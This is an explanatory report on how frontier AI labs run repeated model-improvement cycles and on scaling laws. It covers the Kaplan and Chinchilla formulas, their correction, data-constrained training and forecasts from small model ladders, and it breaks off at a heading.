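# AI organisations built around repeated model improvement, and the returns to growing compute

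## What these organisations are and how one improvement cycle runs

Frontier labs are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest current capability and organise their staff, money and hardware around training the next, better one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main product is the large language model, a program that reads and writes text, including code. A lab trains a model, releases it, studies where it fails, and uses the income and the lessons to build a stronger successor, usually with more computing power. Microsoft's AI division wants to become such a lab. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, its head, Suleyman (2026), describes "an organization that can continuously improve, cycle after cycle" as its staff apply more compute, better data and sharper evaluation.

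Compute here means the computing work used to train, test and run models. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Large training runs take around 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

Companies whose income depends on the next model start on it without a break, whereas members of a university laboratory publish an answer to one question and turn to another. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, worked much like a university laboratory even on a large modelling project. Its team worked from mid-July to 21 November 2024 on Tülu 3, a set of methods for refining an existing model, and evaluated about 1,000 versions. The team did not go straight on to Tülu 4 because its members had other interests, according to the Interconnects newsletter post *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*.

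An ordinary software firm also stays with one product, but it can improve one feature and leave the rest alone. A language model is trained as a whole, so a change to its early training has to wait for one of the few big runs a lab makes each year, as Interconnects notes, although later refinements can be made almost continuously. Microsoft is both kinds of company, and the news outlet Semafor judges it as a software firm, arguing that the real test of Suleyman's machine would be better software rather than benchmark scores.

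### One cycle, step by step

Labs guard the details of this process, but *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a mid-sized model that the company released in June 2026, gives an unusually full account of one round.

The round starts with small experiments, where testing a bad idea uses little compute. Microsoft's researchers trained a "ladder" of models of the same design at rising sizes. The smallest used 365 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each piece of text. Many ideas that help a small model help a large one less, so the researchers looked for advantages that lasted as the models grew. They scored each advantage by how much training compute it saved. A score of 1.3 meant that the old design would have needed 30% more compute to do as well. They added every change they accepted to the baseline that the next idea had to beat.

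These experiments produce a recipe: the model's size and layout, the mixture of training text, and the amount of it. Choosing a recipe involves commercial judgement as well as measurement. Microsoft's researchers gave coding half the weight in their combined score and general knowledge a tenth. They split large parts of the network into 512 sub-networks, of which only eight work on any given piece of text. A split into 1,024 did better in the experiments, but the researchers kept 512 to balance quality against the cost of training and running the model. They also trained a fairly compact model on several times more text than they used in most of their design experiments, because a compact model is cheaper to run for customers. Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer a request, including any long reasoning before the answer, and a lab pays for it with every request, whereas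 it pays for a training run only once.

Then comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each batch of predictions the training program compares them with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. Microsoft's model went through 30 trillion tokens this way, and then another 3.55 trillion with more science, mathematics and code, on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule of thumb for the cost: about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the adjustment. Microsoft's model has 962 billion parameters but uses 34.7 billion of them for any one token, so the sum is

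6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP,

somewhat below the range of the largest runs. Failures and slowdowns cost the team 51 hours, about a tenth of the running time, which implies a run of roughly three weeks.

The product of this stage is a base model. It has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but nothing has yet trained it to behave as an assistant or to work through a long task. Labs judge it mainly by its pretraining loss, the average error of its next-token predictions on text that they kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm. With made-up probabilities:

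| Text so far | Actual next token | Model's probability for it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.00. If a later model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 and the other two probabilities stay the same, its loss is 1.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Some sources call the loss log-perplexity.

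Loss suits a lab that runs many experiments because it takes little compute to calculate and depends little on formatting details. A small model can fail a multiple-choice exam, by contrast, because it has not yet learned how such exams work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that a lab can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, not the quality of its finished work, and two losses are comparable only if they come from the same test text, tokenized the same way.

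Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards answers that score well. Microsoft AI trained three specialists from its base model, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and the use of software tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then merged their abilities into a single model. None was trained on worked examples of reasoning beforehand, so they developed their chains of reasoning during RL. Raschka's summary is that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages let the model access it. Microsoft's researchers describe the gains as "log-linear" over thousands of steps, which means that scores can keep rising for a long time, but each equal rise requires multiplying the amount of training.

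Evaluation runs alongside all of this and ends in a set of final tests. Public test questions tend to leak into training text, often with their solutions, so Microsoft's researchers relied on private ones for daily work. They also reported the finished model's scores on public benchmarks, including 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition and 52.8% on a hard set of software engineering tasks, and hired people to compare its answers blind with those of other models. These raters preferred the new model in 49% of comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and preferred Sonnet in 45%. The new model lost to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, 43% to 52%. Throughout development, other testers tried to provoke harmful answers in more than 2,170 staged conversations, and the researchers turned what they found into new training data. The success rate of such attacks fell by about 22% in the categories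 the researchers treated as most urgent.

Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, so it is hard to compare models from different years. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Releasing a model brings in money and information, and some of the information goes straight into the next cycle. Microsoft's private tests include coding sessions between people and its earlier models, and its list of successful attacks now serves as a checklist for later cycles. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly taking part in building their own next versions. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists revenue,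 feedback, and a view of future demand as benefits of wider use, the last of which helps the company decide how much to invest. The next budget is normally larger. Suleyman expects the compute used to train frontier models to grow another thousandfold in three years. That forecast comes from a company that also sells computing capacity, but it indicates the scale on which these organisations plan.

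### Where the plan came from

OpenAI became convinced through experience that more compute would keep improving its results, before anyone there had a formula for the relationship. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates this conviction to around 2017, when several unrelated projects, including robotics and programs that learned by playing against themselves, all kept improving as they received more compute. The company then sought far more compute than it had first planned and narrowed its research to a few directions that could use it.

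In the 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues quantified the idea. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell smoothly and predictably as model size, data and compute grew. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% when data and training time were plentiful. The model's proportions, such as its depth and width, hardly affected the loss. Returns diminished when only the model or only the data grew.

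Labs could now estimate the result of a large training run before paying for it, which let them present much bigger runs to investors as something other than a gamble. But the estimates covered only prediction error and were based on models that are tiny by present standards, and the researchers expected the curve to flatten eventually. Even a good forecast of prediction error doesn't establish what a new model will be able to do. Pachocki writes that large runs are still experiments and that "we are sometimes surprised by their results".

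Several of the people behind the study left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, which bet on scale from the start. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the research, are co-founders and now Anthropic's chief science officer and chief architect. Dario Amodei, who guided the project, is chief executive.

### The main organisations in late 2026

OpenAI's models reached more than one billion active users and two million businesses by July 2026. Anthropic stands out for how little compute its models have needed. McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took under 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

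Google DeepMind can use TPUs, chips designed by Google. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. OpenAI has also started designing its own chips, with one named Jalapeño. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, presents it as one layer of a single system that runs from data centres to consumer products. Meta can fund model development with advertising revenue from its social networks, so it depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on selling access to its models. SpaceX, whose xAI business makes the Grok models, owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

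The leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, publish many of their models for anyone to download. They work with much less hardware than the leading American labs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The gap in results is narrower. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek V4 at about 150 on the ECI, level with xAI's Grok 4.3 and eight points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

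### Three claims behind the bet

Spending more on each cycle makes sense if models keep improving, if compute causes the improvement, and if the improvement earns back its cost. These are separate claims, though enthusiasts and critics often treat them as one. A lab could train better models every year, owe the gains to compute, and still lose money on them.

The claim that models have kept improving is the easiest to support. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the ECI, which measures performance on tasks, has also risen by 14 points a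 year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

Charts of this kind have dates rather than compute on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* treats scale as the dominant factor in progress. But over the same years labs also improved their data and methods, and Anthropic reached the frontier with runs of moderate size. Raschka asks for OpenAI's chart to be redrawn with training FLOP in place of dates. Pachocki's partial answer is that better methods tend to come from places with plenty of compute. If so, compute matters partly through the experiments it makes possible, and the size of the final training run understates its contribution.

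In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief reports that the company's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, while annualised revenue grew tenfold to more than $20 billion (Friar, 2026). Friar argues that more compute would have brought in customers faster. However, the same figures would appear if customers came first and OpenAI bought compute to serve them. The figures also leave out what the compute cost, so they cannot show whether the growth was profitable.

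## Scaling laws: the forecast behind each larger training run

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a training run from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Researchers fit the formula to many small runs, then use it to forecast the loss of a run too expensive to repeat. In *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* (June 2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng treats the laws mainly as a guide to dividing a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more text.

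Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study, gave the law its best-known form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the run, because even a perfect predictor cannot be certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model too small to capture all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on too little text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents α and β. Because each term follows a power law, doubling the number of parameters always cuts A/N^α by the same proportion. If α is 0.34, for instance, the cut is 21%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a hundred billion.

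To find the formula's five constants, the DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A program then searched for the values that brought the formula closest to all the measured losses, and found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

### Bigger models or more text

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had studied how to split training compute between model size and text. Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the model's size in parameters and D is the amount of text in tokens. This is the rule of thumb that gave 7 × 10^24 FLOP for Microsoft's model. With compute fixed, a bigger model therefore has to read less text. They advised labs to put most of any new compute into size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data". In their fit, the best model size grows in proportion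 to C^0.73 and the amount of text only in proportion to C^0.27, so a lab with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, each in proportion to about C^0.5, or 3.2 times for a tenfold increase in compute. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter. Two of their three methods did not depend on the formula. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the larger models fewer tokens so that every run in a group used the same compute. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget form a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones use up the budget before training on enough text. The bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. In the other method, they trained each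 size of model for four lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.

Developers had meanwhile built their models along the lines that Kaplan and colleagues suggested. Parameter counts rose quickly from 2020 to 2022, while the amount of text hardly moved:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
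| Jurassic (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their advice. It used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula puts Gopher's loss 0.30 above the floor, with 0.25 of that due to too little text and 0.05 to limited size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also needed much less compute to run. The comparison is good evidence because the team made the prediction before training the model, but it covers only one pair of large runs, and a few other training details differed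 between them.

### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

The published constants allow a rough forecast for runs of the size that labs make today. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². For 10^25 FLOP, N is the square root of 10^25/120, or 289 billion parameters, and D is 5.8 trillion tokens. The size term is then 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.052 and the text term 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.110. The same steps for a smaller and a larger budget give:

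| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Text term | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.076 | 0.151 | 0.23 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.16 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 0.035 | 0.079 | 0.11 |

Returns diminish because each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining excess loss. The loss keeps falling, but going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers it by 0.066, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by 0.047 and takes ten times as much additional compute. Each added FLOP in the second step therefore lowers the loss about one-fourteenth as much. To remove the same share of the excess every year, a lab has to multiply its compute by the same factor every year, and halving the excess takes about a hundredfold increase. Suleyman's forecast of a thousandfold increase in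 three years would remove roughly two thirds of it.

But these constants contain a mistake. In Epoch AI's replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and refitted the formula. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the original study's other two methods pointed to 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original error ranges were also far too narrow. The replicators estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team probably made fewer than 500. One of the team's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the runs' errors instead of adding them, which made it stop before finding the best values. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the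 published text added to the error.

The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and they bring the formula back to about 20 tokens per parameter. In the worked example, the excess becomes 0.14, 0.09 and 0.06. A tenfold increase in compute now removes about 34% of the excess, and a fiftyfold increase halves it. The correction makes returns somewhat better but doesn't change the advice on splitting compute. It also suggests that the training habits of 2020 to 2022 used more compute than necessary, since a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

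The floor, E, remains hard to locate because Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of it has a standard error of 0.03, about half the excess loss at 10^26 FLOP. The fit doesn't establish whether a run of that size is close to the floor or whether loss could still fall substantially. A forecast at 10^26 FLOP is also a long extrapolation, to about 170 times Chinchilla's compute and more than 30,000 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend at the upper end of their data, which suggested to them that the best models for very large budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated.

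Kaplan and colleagues saw that their extrapolation had to fail eventually, because their formulas have no floor and the predicted loss would drop to zero. They calculated that their trends would contradict each other at around 10^4 petaflop-days (9 × 10^23 FLOP), give or take a factor of ten. Their recipe increased the amount of training text so slowly that the model would run short of it. They guessed that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point. The largest runs are now about a hundred times bigger. The contradiction goes away if the amount of text grows as fast as the model does.

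### Why the two studies disagreed

The two teams had asked the same question about the same kind of model and obtained exponents of 0.73 and 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment that training makes to the parameters after each batch of text. Developers usually follow a schedule that raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training and then lowers it towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, lasting about 130 billion tokens. When they measured a model's loss partway through, its learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than in a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues set the length of the schedule separately for each run.

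The explanation is plausible, but it fails when tested. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the 2020 set-up and changed one thing after another, over more than 900 runs. The table gives the exponent that links the best model size to compute, for one of their two datasets:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
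| Also counting the compute of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the learning rate and batch size for each model size, without any decay | 0.50 |

The 2020 study measured an exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for the effect of batch size. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of training hardly mattered, although Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it essential. Their exponent appeared even with no decay.

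The way Kaplan and colleagues counted model size and compute mattered most. They left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers at the start of the model, because their trends looked cleaner without them, and the compute of the last layer, which turns numbers back into tokens. These parts are a small share of the total in a large model, but in Porian and colleagues' smallest models, leaving out the last layer missed roughly 90% of the compute. As a tiny model grows, its counted size rises much faster than its true size, so the best model size seems to increase more steeply with compute than it really does.

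Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, think this is almost a full explanation. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, removed the uncounted parameters, and simulated training curves for models in the 2020 size range. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they did not.

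The argument resumed in 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI, wrote that the original law was wrong because of a bug in its learning-rate schedule. On this view, the decay flattened every training curve near 130 billion tokens and made training on more text look useless. Wallstreetcn's sensational article *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* blames the bug for years of wasted computing. It also reports that Weng treats the counting of parameters as the main explanation in the later research. The experiments favour Weng's account. Learning-rate settings did distort the result, as Almeida argued, but most of the damage came from the warmup, which was so long that small models had barely finished it by the time they should have stopped training.

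Labs can now avoid the problem of fixed schedules. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues tested a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. Researchers can branch off a cooldown at any point in one long run, so a single run can supply results for many training lengths. But the episode is a reason for caution about fits in general, since choices that seem minor greatly changed the advice. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers often leave out details needed to reproduce their fits.

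### When there is not enough text

The discussion so far assumes that a model sees each piece of text once and that more is always available. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. At 20 tokens per parameter, four times the compute requires twice the text, so demand for text doubles every year while the supply barely grows. Labs shrink the supply further when they filter text to raise its quality.

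The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. Researchers call each pass an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that a few passes cost very little. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went four times through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. To describe how the benefit fades, the study replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of text:

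effective D = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant for how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* is 15, four passes (R = 3) count as 3.7 passes' worth of new text, forty count as 14.9, and no number of passes can count for more than 16.

In this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice they do become harmful, because the model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which researchers call overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters to measure the damage. They kept the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty. Its simplest version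 is

P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its text. In their more detailed fits, each additional pass does more harm than the last.

The two approaches lead to different purchases. Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, worked out the best model according to each formula, and trained all three (the losses here are the logarithms of the perplexities they report):

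| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.7 billion | 10 | 3.02 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.95 billion | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

With scarce text and ample compute, a larger model trained for fewer passes did best. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, still advises practitioners to favour more passes when text is limited. That advice goes back to the 2023 study, but as Kim and colleagues point out, the 2023 fit excluded most of the runs that had overfitted. The direct comparison by Lovelace and colleagues is better evidence, though only for small models.

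Kim and colleagues studied how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the data raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. With weight decay at about 30 times the usual strength for the largest models, loss fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay helps, cutting their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

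Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions worked better still, with an estimated limit of 3.27 for models of 300 million parameters. Using both larger models and more of them, Kim and colleagues reached a limit that the ordinary method would have needed about five times as much text to match. Running many models for every request would take a lot of computation, but the team trained a single small model to imitate a group of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

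Extra compute can thus partly substitute for text. But a lab can make a fivefold saving only once, and it covers just over two years of growth if demand for text doubles annually. The experiments also used only 200 million tokens, about a ninety-thousandth of the text in the 10^26 FLOP example. The extrapolations of Kim and colleagues suggest that the saving persists with more text, but they have not shown this near the scale of a frontier lab.

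Other researchers are trying to cover both situations with one law. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fixes the supply of unique tokens, leaves compute unlimited, and looks for the lowest loss achievable with any combination of passes over the data, model size and settings. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) converts each reused token into an equivalent amount of fresh text, and distinguishes runs limited by compute, by text or by model size. The distinction matters to labs because ten times the compute improves a run that lacks text much less than it improves the run in the worked example.

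### What the formula leaves out

Scaling laws summarise experiments, and no accepted theory guarantees that they will continue to hold. For now, confidence in a forecast has to come from the training runs it is based on. In one attempt at a theory, *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu attributes part of the loss to interference between features, which arises because a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. This interference shrinks as the model gets wider.

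The constants also depend on how the model is trained. Besiroglu and colleagues note one study in which better text lowered the ideal number of tokens per parameter. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods and data that reach the same result with less compute, shifts the whole curve. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that this is why the laws have stayed useful. Lu treats C as an abstract quantity of work that takes fewer resources as labs become more efficient. Returns to that work diminish as the formula predicts, but the resources needed grow more slowly than the work itself.

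The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on LessWrong, he thinks the laws describe poor returns and that progress will soon stall unless AI speeds up research or labs find another way to scale. Progress had not stalled by late 2026, when the labs' own loss curves were still falling. But methods improved over the same period, and labs have added much longer RL, while the formula covers only pretraining. The continued progress is therefore weak evidence for or against Ord's claim, which is about what happens without such help.

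Scaling laws forecast loss rather than income, and labs depart from the 20-token rule for commercial reasons. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. With the corrected constants, a run of 10^25 FLOP at 200 tokens per parameter produces a model less than a third the size of the one at 20 tokens, so each answer takes less than a third as much compute, while the loss is only about 0.01 higher. Kim and colleagues report that some developers use around 2,000 tokens per parameter, and Microsoft trained its model on nearly 1,000 for each parameter in use at a time.

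Nor does the formula contain anything about usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, develop this into an argument for continued investment. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole. The chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

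H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can complete ten times longer, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. If customers pay for long pieces of work, as employers pay for people's time, short tests understate the value of further progress. Sinha and colleagues point to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR had found that this horizon was doubling about every seven months.

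The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that more compute will make models accurate enough. The length of task a model can complete is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate per step, so tasks ten times longer require about a tenth of the error rate. If the error rate fell only as fast as the excess loss in the worked example, ten times the compute would make tasks about 1.4 times longer, which is still a diminishing return. Whether the error rate falls that slowly is an empirical question.

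Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this test, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit did not appear to shrink with size. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family of models.

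They also found that accuracy per step varies, although the simple formula assumes it is constant. When they planted wrong totals in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later on, and larger models were just as prone to this. Models trained by RL to reason before answering did not have the problem. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than about six numbers at once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, managed 2,176. These lengths do not carry over to real tasks, which are messier and often allow a model to notice and undo an error. But much of the improvement came from RL and inference compute, neither of which is included in a formula in N and D.

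## How a lab tests ideas and divides its compute

Labs settle most design questions on small models before starting a full-size training run. At the few companies whose spending outsiders can estimate, these trials and other development work cost several times as much as the runs that produce the finished models.

### From a small trial to the final run

Suppose a researcher wants to test a new arrangement of a model's layers. She trains one small model with the change and one without it, using the same text and the same amount of compute for each. If the change lowers the loss, she repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, on a scaling ladder like Microsoft's, to see whether the advantage grows, stays the same or shrinks.

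Microsoft's researchers scored each advantage by the training compute it saved. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such a score a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 means the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to do equally well.

Once the accepted changes form a complete recipe, the team uses it to train models of several sizes and fits a curve to their losses. The table below shows the arithmetic. The first three rows are calculated from the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues instead of being measured, and the last three are forecasts based only on those rows.

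| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (small run) | 2.553 | |
| 10^21 (small run) | 2.306 | 0.247 |
| 10^22 (small run) | 2.142 | 0.164 |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 2.033 | 0.109 |
| 10^24 (forecast) | 1.961 | 0.072 |
| 10^25 (forecast) | 1.913 | 0.048 |

If loss follows a power law above a floor, each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by a fixed fraction of the previous fall. Here the fraction is 0.164/0.247, or 0.66, and repeatedly multiplying the fall by this fraction gives the later rows. The full formula gives a loss of 1.914 at 10^25 FLOP, so extrapolating from three runs that together used about a thousandth of the big run's compute predicts its loss almost exactly.

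Real measurements are less exact. If the third run had ended at 2.132 instead of 2.142, perhaps because it was tuned slightly better, the same steps would give 1.862 at 10^25 FLOP. An error of 0.01 on the ladder becomes an error of 0.05 in the forecast, which is more than half of the excess loss remaining at that scale. Labs therefore train many models for a ladder and tune them all with equal care.

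After the full run starts, the staff can also use the forecast to check whether the loss is what they expected. A gap may come from a software bug, faulty chips or bad text. They have to allow for the learning rate, which keeps the loss higher in the middle of a run. They need other experiments for the later stages of training because, as Kaplan stresses, pretraining loss does not depend on RL.

### Forecasts that developers have published

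OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is training compute, c is the floor, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The team made the forecast shortly after the big run began, without using any of its partial results. The final loss, measured on OpenAI's own unpublished code, came out very close to the curve.

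The team also tried to forecast a more practical measure, the share of short programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. Models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute gave good predictions for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On one reasoning test where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the forecast, and the public learned of it only after it had succeeded.

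Researchers connected with the Allen Institute for AI have published ladders that others can check. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the test scores of larger models in two steps. They predicted each larger model's loss on the correct answers from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, then predicted its accuracy from that loss. For two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by more on others. The ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

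A lab often only needs to know which of two options is better, and testing both at a single small size may be enough. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 different collections of text. Ranking the collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a model with 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. They also tried eight methods that extrapolate from several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute. But about one in five predictions was still wrong when the larger model was less than seven times the size of the smaller one, and frontier labs extrapolate much further.

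### GPT-4.5 as a training project

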